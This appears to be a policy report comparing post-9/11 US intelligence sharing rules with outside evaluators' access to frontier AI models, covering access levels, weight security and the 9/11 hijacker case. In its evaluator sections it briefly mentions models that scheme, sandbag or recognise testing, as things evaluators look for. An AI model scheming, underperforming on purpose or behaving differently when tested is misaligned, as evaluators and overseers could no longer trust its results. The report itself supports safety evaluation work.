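# Need to know, need to share: what US intelligence reform after 9/11 suggests for outside access to frontier AI models

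## Secrecy, sharing and access to AI models: the background

An intelligence report about a planned attack protects nobody until it reaches someone who can stop the attack. Similarly, if a company says its new frontier AI model will not help a stranger build a weapon, the public has little reason to rely on that claim until people outside the company have tested the model. In both cases, safety depends on giving the right outsiders access, but each additional person with access is another who might steal the report or model, or lose it through carelessness.

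US intelligence agencies have had to balance secrecy against sharing for decades. *Intelligence Information* (2011), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, called this a paradox because intelligence is useful only if the people who need it can get it, but sharing it more widely increases the risk of compromise. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, talked about finding the "sweet spot" between sharing intelligence and protecting it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agencies leaned towards secrecy. Investigators then found clues to the plot scattered across separate agencies' files, and the 9/11 Commission called for a "need to share". Within a decade, a few people with authorised access had begun copying and leaking very large quantities of secrets.

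AI developers face a newer version of the same choice. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) was an early statement of it: outside examiners need access to a model and information about how its developer built it, but wider access makes it more likely that the model, or the method for building it, will spread irreversibly. The question is which of the intelligence agencies' lessons, if any, apply to AI developers.

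### How the United States guards its secrets

The basic rules for classified information come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which remains in force. It sets three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, which means an agency has found them eligible after a background investigation. They must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means officials have determined that they require the specific information to carry out, or help with, an authorised government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself entitle an analyst to open a Top Secret file.

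A security clearance is a judgement about a person, while need to know is a judgement about whether that person needs a particular piece of information. Somebody has to make that second judgement again for each piece, and the holder of a report often cannot tell who would find it useful. The Congressional Research Service quotes a presidential commission that argued in 2005 that a rigid need-to-know rule does not suit a computer network, because the provider of information cannot be sure when a user needs it. The rule is especially hard to apply in counterterrorism, where analysts piece plots together from visa applications, flight manifests and fragments of conversation, any one of which may look unimportant to the office that collected it.

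For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which further restrict access within a classification level. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) lists some well-known ones, such as HCS, for intelligence from human sources. A person with a Top Secret clearance but no admission to HCS cannot read HCS material. Some compartments are "unacknowledged", so only the people inside them know they exist. That makes need to know even harder to apply, because people cannot ask for a file they don't know exists. Officials may create a compartment only if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules cannot protect it. Congress tightened its oversight of compartments in 2022, partly out of concern that they were keeping material from people who needed it for their work.

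Compartmented information also has to stay in approved places. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), allows staff to store, use or discuss it only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), which can be a room, a vault or a whole building. *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), said there were probably thousands of SCIFs, each needing formal inspection and approval. The directive also requires agencies to build SCIFs so that other agencies can use them. A common standard of protection makes it easier for agencies to trust each other with secrets.

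On paper, then, the system already favours sharing among people who qualify. Under the order, agency heads must make classified information accessible to such people "to the maximum extent possible", and officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that need to know versus need to share may be a false choice, since information must always go to everyone with a genuine need, however many they are. That principle is right, but it gives little help to an official who does not know who needs a particular report.

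### Withholding and leaking

Such a system can fail by withholding information from someone who needed it or by letting it reach someone who should never have had it. Leaks are much easier to see, because they happen on a particular date, put documents where anyone can read them, and usually have a culprit. Withholding leaves almost no trace. The analyst who never receives a report does not know to complain, and the official who did not send it may have followed every rule. The harm shows only if something terrible happens and investigators then compare files from several agencies that nobody compared at the time, and they may still find no one to punish.

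The written rules also favour withholding. Executive Order 13526 lists sanctions for unauthorised disclosure and also for wrongful classification. It does not specifically list failure to pass a properly classified report to a colleague who needed it, which could be punished only under a catch-all clause about breaking any other provision. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who release secrets can face very harsh punishment, and that some observers think agencies withhold information because it gives them leverage in policy debates. An official who is unsure about a request therefore has good reason to refuse it, since a mistaken approval can end a career and a mistaken refusal will probably never come to light. This argument rests on incentives, and nobody can test it by counting the useful reports that went unread.

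The process for correcting excessive secrecy is also slow. In August 2026, the government panel that hears appeals over what should stay classified had more than 1,200 waiting. Over half were there because an agency had missed a deadline, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by ISOO, the office that supervises classification. Most such appeals come from members of the public who want old secrets released, so the backlog is only indirect evidence about sharing between agencies.

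None of this proves that the agencies withhold too much. A leak can expose a foreigner who has helped the United States and get that person killed. No one can undo a leak, but an agency can still share a report it has withheld, though that may be too late to prevent an attack. Irreversibility is the best reason to err towards secrecy, and it applies at least as strongly to AI models.

### Frontier models and the people who test them

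A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, typically a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the weights. Companies with "closed" models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions and receive answers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, describes the weights as the "crown jewels" because an attacker who obtains them gains a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. Unlike a stolen document, which reveals information, copied weights give the thief a working model that can be run without the developer's filters, monitoring or permission.

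Companies also hold secrets of a more familiar kind, the techniques and know-how that make models better. Some of these fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, much as a spy's name does. For such secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends two methods that intelligence agencies use, compartments and need to know.

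Developers test their own models, but commercial pressure and familiarity can make them miss problems, so they increasingly bring in external evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes the main ones. METR measures, among other things, how far AI can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity.

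Governments have set up safety institutes for similar work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 it has concentrated on national security, including examining rival countries' systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days with a new model before its release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

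The US government owns its intelligence secrets and writes the rules on who may see them, whereas AI companies own their models and, in the United States, mostly decide for themselves who gets access. AI safety institutes therefore depend on the companies' goodwill, which affects what the institutes can tell each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that sharing unreleased test results, model access or weights with other countries' institutes could damage relations with the companies, which fear leaks to competitors.

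The risks of withholding and leaking information also apply to AI models. If a model's weights leak, copies appear on the internet and the leak becomes public. If evaluators get too little access and miss a dangerous ability, their report looks the same as a report on a safe model.

### Three levels of access

"Access" to an AI model can mean anything from using a chat window to working inside the company. Evaluators and developers usually distinguish black-box access (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box access (seeing or changing some of the model's internals) and white-box access (full access to the internals). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds two further dimensions, the information the developer shares and the time it allows, and combines them with the type of model access to define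 access levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts; read answers and written reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch safety filters off | Outline of training topics; the model's standing instructions; details of safeguards; bare statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
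| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1; train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see the probability behind each word; see the safety filters' verdicts | All of AL1; tool configurations and settings; a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | All of AL2; read and change the model's internal states; train it further towards any objective | All of AL2; detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

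Suppose evaluators worry that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, but it does badly on the test questions. At AL1, they can put the same questions to a version not trained to refuse, and read its written reasoning, to learn whether the model lacks the knowledge or was only declining to answer. At AL2, they can see what probability the model gave the right answer even when it answered wrongly, which gives a more reliable estimate of its ability from fewer trials. They can also train it a little further on virology examples to find out whether it has an ability the test did not reveal. At AL3, they can search the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

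Deeper access carries more risk. The probabilities available at AL2 can reveal the model's size and design, and the internals visible at AL3 could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Hurel and her co-authors list seven such risks, including theft, accidental exposure and log-ins that keep working after the evaluation ends. But an evaluator can have white-box access without holding the weights. The developer can keep them on its servers and offer the tools through a controlled connection, or have the evaluator come to its offices. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for companies today. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

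They matched the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. They read the code as requiring at least AL1, but concede that it is open to interpretation. Access in practice has often fallen below that minimum. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a week or less, compared with the code's 20 business days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that evaluators often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage caps. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo has an obvious interest in getting that access, but the problem it describes is real.

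### Earlier comparisons

Several authors have borrowed ideas from intelligence work when writing about AI. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish come closest to the comparison in this report, in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*. They start from the leak of a model in January 2024, after the French company Mistral had shared the full model with business partners. They reason that companies might respond to such leaks by letting auditors only send queries, which is too little access for a good audit. They propose giving auditors full access to the weights in secure rooms that allow no phones or drives that could carry the weights out. They leave the cost and the loss of auditors' productivity for later work.

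*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead uses the sharing of secrets among close allies as a model. It warns that secrecy and compartmentalization contributed to Cold War panics, such as the American fear of a "bomber gap" with the Soviet Union, by keeping people from checking the claims behind them.

These works borrow ideas for secure rooms, rules and alliances from the intelligence agencies, but none examines what happened when the agencies loosened need to know after 2001 or tightened their controls after the first big leak. No author appears to have compared that history with the AI cases, so this report draws on separate records of each. The comparison depends on whether the leaks came from sharing itself or from sharing without checks on what one person could copy, and on whether evaluators with little access have missed dangers that fuller access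 would have caught.

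## The 9/11 hijackers and what the commissions concluded

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 on 11 September 2001 and crashed it into the Pentagon. US intelligence officials had noticed both men some twenty months earlier. The CIA knew by January 2000 that Mihdhar held a US visa and learned in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but FBI investigators knew neither fact until late August 2001. The case became the best-known argument for loosening need to know, but it supports that argument only in part, because some officials withheld what they knew while others had the information and did not act on it.

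The fullest account comes from the 9/11 Commission, a ten-member bipartisan panel that Congress and President Bush set up in 2002. It published its report in July 2004.

### Twenty months of missed chances

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications linked to men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials suspected "an operational cadre", but NSA staff did not try to identify the men. They saw their job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and no request came. The 9/11 Commission found that a check of the NSA's own database would promptly have turned up the name Nawaf al-Hazmi. The State Department could then have found that Hazmi had obtained a US visa in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, at almost the same time as Khalid al-Mihdhar.

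In early January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to Kuala Lumpur, where he met other suspected terrorists. On the way, officers obtained a photocopy of his passport, which contained a US visa. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress in 2002 that this gave the agency "the level of detail needed to watchlist him", according to Creators' *Too Little, Too Late*. A watchlist entry would have alerted visa officers and border inspectors, but CIA staff did not watchlist him or tell the FBI about the visa. On 8 January Mihdhar and two companions flew on to Bangkok, and the CIA's warning reached officials there too late for anyone to follow them. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

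In early March US officials in Bangkok cabled that Hazmi had taken that flight. Several people in the CIA's Bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none acted on it. The officer who had handled the case in January had moved on to other work.

Mihdhar returned to Yemen in June 2000. In October al-Qaeda bombed an American destroyer, the USS *Cole*, in a Yemeni port, and the FBI began a criminal investigation. In January 2001 an informant shared by the CIA and FBI looked at a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur and said he was 90 per cent certain it showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. This meant Mihdhar had met one of the *Cole* plotters, but the FBI's *Cole* investigators did not find out until after 11 September. The Commission attributed this to circumstance more than ill will. The informant spoke almost no English, the FBI agent present did not understand his languages,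 and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not read, and the officer later did not remember it.

In May 2001, as reports of coming attacks multiplied, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the cables from early 2000. He saw that Mihdhar had a visa and that Hazmi had gone to Los Angeles, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about an attack in South-East Asia, and he never raised the men's travel to the United States with his FBI counterpart.

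John's interest led to a meeting in New York on 11 June, at which "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed the *Cole* investigators three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. They asked why someone had taken the pictures and where the rest were. Jane had searched Intelink, a classified network that works like the web, and had found the NSA's reports about the meeting. Those reports carried a warning against showing them to criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she did not share their contents. She had found nothing about the visa because the CIA had not circulated its own reports. "Dave", a CIA analyst in the room, knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him about these, and he did not mention them. He later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything.

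Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

The search began only because John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable, and the next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country. Both hijackers went on the watchlist on 24 August. On 28 August Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar, marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search, but Jane told him that he could not and had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and on 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

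The Commission listed ten lost "operational opportunities", seven of them in this case. Another concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, whom immigration officers arrested in Minnesota in August 2001 after he aroused suspicion at a flight school. The FBI agent on the case thought he was planning a hijacking. Tenet received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September. The last two were that CIA staff did not link Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a wanted terrorist, with earlier reports of a plotter nicknamed "Mukhtar", and that neither agency linked the men in the United States with the general warnings of an attack.

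### The wall

Jane had invoked "the wall" against the *Cole* investigator. This was officials' name for the barriers between intelligence work and criminal investigation, which began as a protection for citizens. Under J. Edgar Hoover the FBI had spied on political figures, including Martin Luther King. After congressional investigators exposed this in the 1970s, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The government did not have to show the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires, and judges worried that prosecutors would use the act to avoid that requirement. They therefore allowed surveillance only if its primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. The Justice Department concluded that prosecutors could hear about the results but could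 not direct the work.

In 1994 the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Agents and prosecutors had consulted so often that a Justice Department official feared a judge might find that they had misused the intelligence warrants. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required agents to share relevant intelligence with prosecutors under set rules, but the 9/11 Commission found that officials misapplied them almost immediately. The office that presented warrant requests to the special court made itself the only channel to prosecutors, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it lost control of the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not give any material from these wiretaps to colleagues on criminal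 cases, and many later believed that they could not share any intelligence with them at all.

The NSA added its own barrier. In December 1999 Reno ordered warnings on reports from the surveillance of three people overseas. NSA staff found it too laborious to separate those reports from the rest, so they put the warning on all reports related to Bin Laden and, by the end of 2000, on all the agency's counterterrorism reports. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a study for the Commission by one of its lawyers, traced Jane's silence in June to this shortcut. Reno's order did not cover the reports on Mihdhar. Jane could have asked for permission to share them, and she got it when she asked in late August, but she still told the *Cole* investigator that he could not keep the request. Dave's information carried no restriction. The 1995 procedures did not apply either, because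 they covered only what the FBI collected in its own intelligence investigations.

John Ashcroft, the Attorney General in 2001, blamed the 1995 rules in his testimony. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Stewart Baker, a former NSA and Homeland Security official, argued that the wall did more than almost anything else to cripple the search. Grewe's defence of the rules calls for some caution because one of the commissioners, Jamie Gorelick, signed a related memorandum in 1995 as deputy attorney general. But Grewe's argument rests on the texts of the procedures and on who collected each item, and it is convincing on those points. Baker is right that officials had reason to fear getting into trouble for sharing. In late 2000 the special court found errors in the FBI's applications, insisted on strict separation in the Bin Laden cases, and made recipients of the material sign a statement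 that they understood the limits on its use. Officials then applied the restrictions to unrelated cases. The law permitted the sharing that mattered in 2001, but officials who had seen colleagues get into trouble took the safer course.

### Penalties for sharing and none for withholding

*How to Do It?*, chapter 13 of the 9/11 Commission's report, generalised from cases like these. The commissioners objected that "need to know" assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will use a piece of information, and that accidental disclosure is a greater danger than failing to share. They thought both assumptions were left over from the Cold War, when each agency could track Soviet tanks and missiles on its own and send out finished reports.

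The commissioners attributed the habit of withholding information to incentives. Officials who shared improperly risked criminal, civil or internal penalties, but could expect little reward for sharing well. "There are no punishments for not sharing information," the commissioners wrote. Officials weren't penalized for classifying too much, either. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification today, still has much the same imbalance. The commissioners wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one, in which officials would feel a duty to make information available because taxpayers had paid for it.

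The 9/11 Commission Report recommended that agencies share more information while still controlling who could read it. When an officer first writes a report, the officer should separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, and should begin with the most shareable version that is still meaningful. An officer could report that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, for example, without revealing how the CIA found out. Agencies would keep their own databases but make them searchable by other agencies. An analyst who found a useful fact could ask for the details behind it, the network's rules would determine whether to grant them, and the system would record the request. The rules would control access to particular data instead of admission to a whole network, and investigators could use the record, or audit trail, to see who had looked at what.

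The commissioners credited this "trusted information network" to a task force of security, technology and legal experts convened by the Markle Foundation, a private American foundation. The task force published its design in December 2003. Besides its decentralised structure, the design relied on technology to hold users to account, with strong authentication to establish who is at the keyboard and logs of what that person does. Speaking for the task force in *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'*, Dempsey (2004) paired the network with privacy guidelines, internal oversight and supervision by Congress. The task force reasoned that "without trust, no one will share". An agency will put a sensitive report on a common network only if it expects to catch anyone who misuses it.

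### Risk management

In March 2005 a second panel, usually called the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, examined the security rules in more depth. President Bush had appointed it to investigate the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons. It, too, had found examples of withholding, such as early doubts about "Curveball", an unreliable Iraqi informant, that never reached many of the analysts who relied on him. *Information Sharing*, a chapter of its report, argued, as mentioned earlier, that a rigid need-to-know rule does not suit a computer network. The commissioners therefore wanted every user to have access to the material broadly available on the network at that user's clearance level, subject to privacy rules. They disliked the word "sharing" because it implied that the agency that collected information owned it.

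They were equally clear about the danger. Careless disclosure could leave informants dead or make a collection system worth billions of dollars useless, and adding users without proper controls would make both more likely. They listed the controls they had in mind:

- strong authentication, including biometric checks such as fingerprints
- audits of what users read, with inquiries into why they opened a particular report
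- software that flags unusual behaviour to security staff
- terminals with no way to copy files to a CD or other removable medium
- lists of named readers for the most sensitive documents, with a catalogue so that other analysts would know the material existed and whom to ask for it

The commissioners said all of this technology was already on sale, but the agencies opened their networks without installing much of it (see the later section on Manning).

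The WMD Commission treated the choice between openness and secrecy as risk management. It wanted the likely harm of disclosure weighed against the likely harm of withholding, instead of any disclosure risk being treated as decisive. The panel expected that the answer would often be to restrict access, but it objected to leaving the decision to the agency that had collected the information, which would naturally undervalue other people's need for it. It proposed a single office responsible for both sharing and security, whose head would answer for withholding too much as well as for disclosing too much. This is a better remedy than the slogan "need to share", because it changes the incentives while recognizing that leaks do real harm.

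### Did the remedy fit the failure?

Many scholars thought that the 9/11 Commission described the events well but drew the wrong conclusions. In *The Perils of Shallow Theory*, Long and Rovner (2005) argued that its reforms did not follow from the causes of the failure. They mainly criticised the reorganisation that Congress enacted in 2004, which put a new national director over the intelligence agencies. The judge Richard Posner also objected that the Commission exaggerated the benefits of central control and neglected the scholarship on surprise attacks. A participant's account in the CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform* begins with a long-running struggle between the CIA and the Pentagon, which suggests that part of the plan was a response to that older dispute.

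The Commission had an argument for central control. In December 1998 Tenet wrote in a memorandum that "We are at war" with al-Qaeda. The head of the NSA thought this applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it applied to everyone else. The commissioners described poor information sharing as a symptom of a deeper problem, which was that nobody was in charge of a case. That is a reasonable explanation of how the agencies lost track of Mihdhar, but it does not show that a new director, several levels above the analysts, would have kept anyone on his case.

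The proposed network is easier to test against the hijacker case because the Commission recorded who had each fact and what they did with it.

| Missed chance | Would a searchable network have helped? |
|---|---|
| January 2000: CIA does not report Mihdhar's visa | Only if someone at the FBI had a reason to search for him |
| March 2000: CIA staff open the cable about Hazmi's flight and do nothing | Possibly, if someone elsewhere had recognised the name |
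| January 2001: the identification of Khallad stays in internal CIA reports | Probably, since the FBI's *Cole* team was investigating him |
| May 2001: John rereads the cables | No, he already had access |
| June 2001: Jane searches and finds no CIA reports | Very likely, since she was looking for exactly this information |
| August 2001: the *Cole* investigator cannot join the search | No, he was excluded by a mistake about the rules |

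The best evidence in favor of the network comes from June 2001. Jane searched and found what the NSA had made available but missed what the CIA had kept in its own files. With the CIA's information, she would have known that a suspect in her own case had a US visa, though she might still have withheld that information from the *Cole* investigators, as she did with the NSA's. Clear rules about what she could pass on would have mattered as much as the ability to search.

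The other cases favour the critics more. John and the readers of the March cable had access but did not see the importance of what they read. Readers at FBI headquarters likewise missed the importance of a July 2001 memo in which an agent in Phoenix warned that Bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. Managers whose names were on the memo did not see it until after the attacks. In the Mihdhar case, the Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have stopped the plot, because al-Qaeda had replaced other operatives who failed to enter the country. It thought investigators would have needed luck to find the two men after 23 August, but believed that detaining them could have derailed the plan.

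Sharing information seems to have helped the government mobilise against terrorism in the last weeks of 1999. After arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border, warnings reached local police and airport managers who had never received such information before, and the public was on the alert. The Commission gave shared information much of the credit for the unusual mobilisation, along with existing worries about computer failures at the millennium. But the CIA lost track of Mihdhar in Bangkok during the same alert, and the head of its al-Qaeda unit thought his exhausted staff might have let up afterwards.

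Both commissions also knew in hindsight which cables mattered, whereas the officials who received them saw many reports that mostly led nowhere. Wider sharing adds to the number of reports officials receive. By 2004, the 9/11 Commission noted, officials were passing almost every reported threat, however doubtful, around the government and even to the President. Dale Watson, who ran counterterrorism at the FBI in 2001, told the commissioners he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at threat information about Bin Laden "instead of two".

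## The sharing reforms and the attacks of 2009

Congress wrote much of the 9/11 Commission's advice into law within five months. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 put a Director of National Intelligence over the agencies and made that official responsible for getting intelligence to the people inside them who needed it. More offices and rules followed. In the last two months of 2009, an army officer shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas, and a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. US agencies already held information about both men. In the Fort Hood case, investigators on loan to the FBI lacked access to information that would have helped them. In the Detroit case, analysts at two agencies had access to the reports but did not connect them.

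### Offices to make sharing routine

The Patriot Act of 2001 had already removed most of the wall between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. But agencies that are allowed to share information do not necessarily do so, and the Congressional Research Service describes the 2004 act as an attempt to make sharing routine. The act gave the new Director "principal authority to ensure maximum availability of and access to intelligence information", as far as national security allowed. The Director was to set common security and computing standards, approve spending on shared computer systems, and write procedures for cases where the need to share a report conflicted with the need to protect its source.

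The act also gave a permanent legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which President Bush had set up by executive order that August. The centre absorbed a smaller, year-old office that had merged reports of terrorist threats. By law its analysts could see everything the government knew about terrorist plots. Their job was to analyse and integrate this intelligence, except for intelligence about purely domestic terrorism, which stayed with the FBI. The centre could assign tasks to other agencies but could not direct their operations. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the centre never took on the full operational role the Commission had wanted.

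Many of the people who might stop an attack, such as police officers and border inspectors, work outside the intelligence agencies. To include them, the act required an Information Sharing Environment covering federal, state, local and tribal bodies. In October 2005, Executive Order 13388 directed agencies to share terrorism information and created a council of the main departments, chaired by the environment's programme manager. The environment was mostly a set of common standards that a very small staff wrote for systems run by others. Kshemendra Paul, the programme manager in 2011, compared the work to setting the specifications for a highway, and told Congress that "we are not pouring the concrete". He had no power to make an agency release a report.

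The Director had less power than the act's wording suggests. In 2011 the Commission's two co-chairs complained that the Director's authority over budgets and staff was still "lamentably ambiguous". An official who cannot move an agency's money or people has to rely largely on rules and persuasion.

### Directive 501: finding a report and reading it

The most detailed of those rules is Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the outgoing Director, Mike McConnell, signed on 21 January 2009, the day after President Obama took office. It replaced "need to share" with a "responsibility to provide". Agencies were to treat the information they collected as a national asset and themselves as its "stewards". The new wording met the WMD Commission's objection that "sharing" implied ownership.

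People looking for information also took on duties. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Information Sharing and Audit Data* lists a "responsibility to discover" information that could help with one's work and a "responsibility to request" it once found. If the directive had applied in June 2001, the CIA would have had to make it possible to find what Dave, its analyst at the New York meeting, knew about Mihdhar, and Jane would have had to look for it and request it.

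The directive separates discovering that an item exists from getting permission to read it. An agency must make everything it collects, and every analysis it writes, available for "discovery by automated means", so that an authorised analyst elsewhere who searches for a name will learn that the agency holds something about it. The directive aims for stewards to make as much as possible readable as soon as an analyst discovers it. Until the agencies had a common system for checking identities, the head of each agency decided which of its staff could take part, according to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009).

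Some items stay out of the catalogue because merely knowing they exist could expose a source. Such exemptions recreate the problem of unacknowledged compartments. Under ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), which supplements the directive, each agency therefore appoints a few senior officials to a review board and clears them to see all information, including most exempt items. A board member who notices something that would help a colleague can request it on their behalf. The Director can restrict what board members see only if the agency that wants the restriction gives a compelling reason.

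When an analyst finds an item and cannot open it, the guidance sets out what happens next:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Send a written request, explaining the analyst's role and mission | The analyst, with copies to both agencies' review boards | No limit |
| If refusing, explain why in writing | The steward | 10 business days |
| Decide whether to contest the refusal | The analyst's review board | 5 business days |
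| Try to settle the dispute, perhaps with an edited version | Both boards together | 7 business days |
| Send an unresolved dispute to the Director's office | Both boards together | 3 business days |
| Check the file and pass it to the Director | A review group in the Director's office | 15 business days |
| Decide in writing | The Director | No limit |

The procedure favours the analyst in two ways. The steward must accept the analyst's own account as proof of need to know unless the steward has specific information to the contrary. To refuse, the steward must give "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk of release significantly outweighs the analyst's need, or that a law, court order or Attorney General's guideline forbids it. Directive 501 made refusing more work, because the steward has to write down reasons that two boards will read, but it added no penalty for withholding.

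The procedure is slow. If everyone uses the full time, an analyst waits 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the Director receives the dispute. In 2001 Mary found the cable about Hazmi's flight only three weeks before the attacks. The guidance allows a faster review when lives are at stake, with no fixed deadline, but the analyst has to recognise the emergency first, and Jane had marked her request to find Mihdhar "Routine".

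Under ODNI's *Subsequent Use of Information* (2010), the recipient of shared information may use it only for the work that justified getting it, must try to judge its reliability, and bears the risk of relying on it. This protects the agency that shared it, which might otherwise worry about how others would use a rough report.

Directive 501 had been in force for less than a year when the attacks came. Stewards had until June 2009 to make their already circulated analytic reports available under the new system, and the agencies were to connect other databases under later plans. The two attacks are therefore a poor test of the directive, though a better one of the offices that Congress had created in 2004, which had been running for five years.

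### The originator's veto

For decades, the "third-agency rule" required an analyst who wanted to pass on another agency's report to get that agency's permission first. A police department could not receive a CIA report from the FBI, for example, unless the CIA agreed. The White House reversed this default at the end of 2009, in Executive Order 13526. An agency may now pass on another's report without asking, provided that the recipient meets the order's usual conditions for access. According to a State Department regulation reproduced on FindLaw, the recipient can be another federal agency or a cleared state, local, tribal or private body. The change covers only documents written after the order took effect.

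The originating agency can still keep its veto by marking a document "originator controlled", or ORCON. The ban is now optional instead of mandatory, so its effect depends on how often agencies use the marking. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* tells them to decide case by case and to avoid ORCON where another marking would protect the information. They may use it for material that would reveal a source or method that an adversary could then defeat, for assessments of weaknesses in computer systems, and for information that a foreign government supplied on condition that it be marked ORCON. They may also use it when a leak "could prompt a foreign government" or a group to begin counterintelligence work. That last ground is broad, because almost any target that learned it was under surveillance would react that way.

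The guidance also makes the veto less rigid in other ways. A recipient can pass a marked report around its own agency and up to its headquarters without asking the originator. To share it with anyone else, the recipient must apply to the originator, which has three days to review the application, generally seven at most, or 24 hours if the matter is urgent. The originator must give written reasons for a refusal, and the recipient can appeal to the Director by the same route as under Directive 501. If there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head can release marked information to people with no clearance. But a recipient needs the originator's permission before acting on a marked report, for instance by opening an investigation or making an arrest.

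There are good reasons to keep some such veto. The agency that recruited an informant knows how easily a detail could identify that person, and foreign services would send less if Washington could not promise to control where their reports went. The hijacker case suggests that the veto did less harm than officials' reluctance to ask for permission. The National Security Agency's warning on its Kuala Lumpur reports worked as an originator's veto, but the agency gave Jane permission when she finally asked in late August 2001.

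### Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, opened fire in a building at Fort Hood where soldiers prepared for deployment. He killed 12 service members and a civilian employee and wounded 32 others. The main account from Congress is *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), by the two senators who led the Senate's homeland security committee. An instructor and a colleague had each called Hasan a "ticking time bomb" during his medical training.

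The FBI knew before the shooting that Hasan had been writing to a man it was investigating as a suspected terrorist. The House Intelligence Committee describes the man as a known terrorist living in Yemen. The messages came to a Joint Terrorism Task Force, a unit in an FBI field office that brings together FBI agents and "detailees", employees on loan from other federal, state and local agencies. That task force flagged Hasan's first messages and passed them to a second task force for an inquiry.

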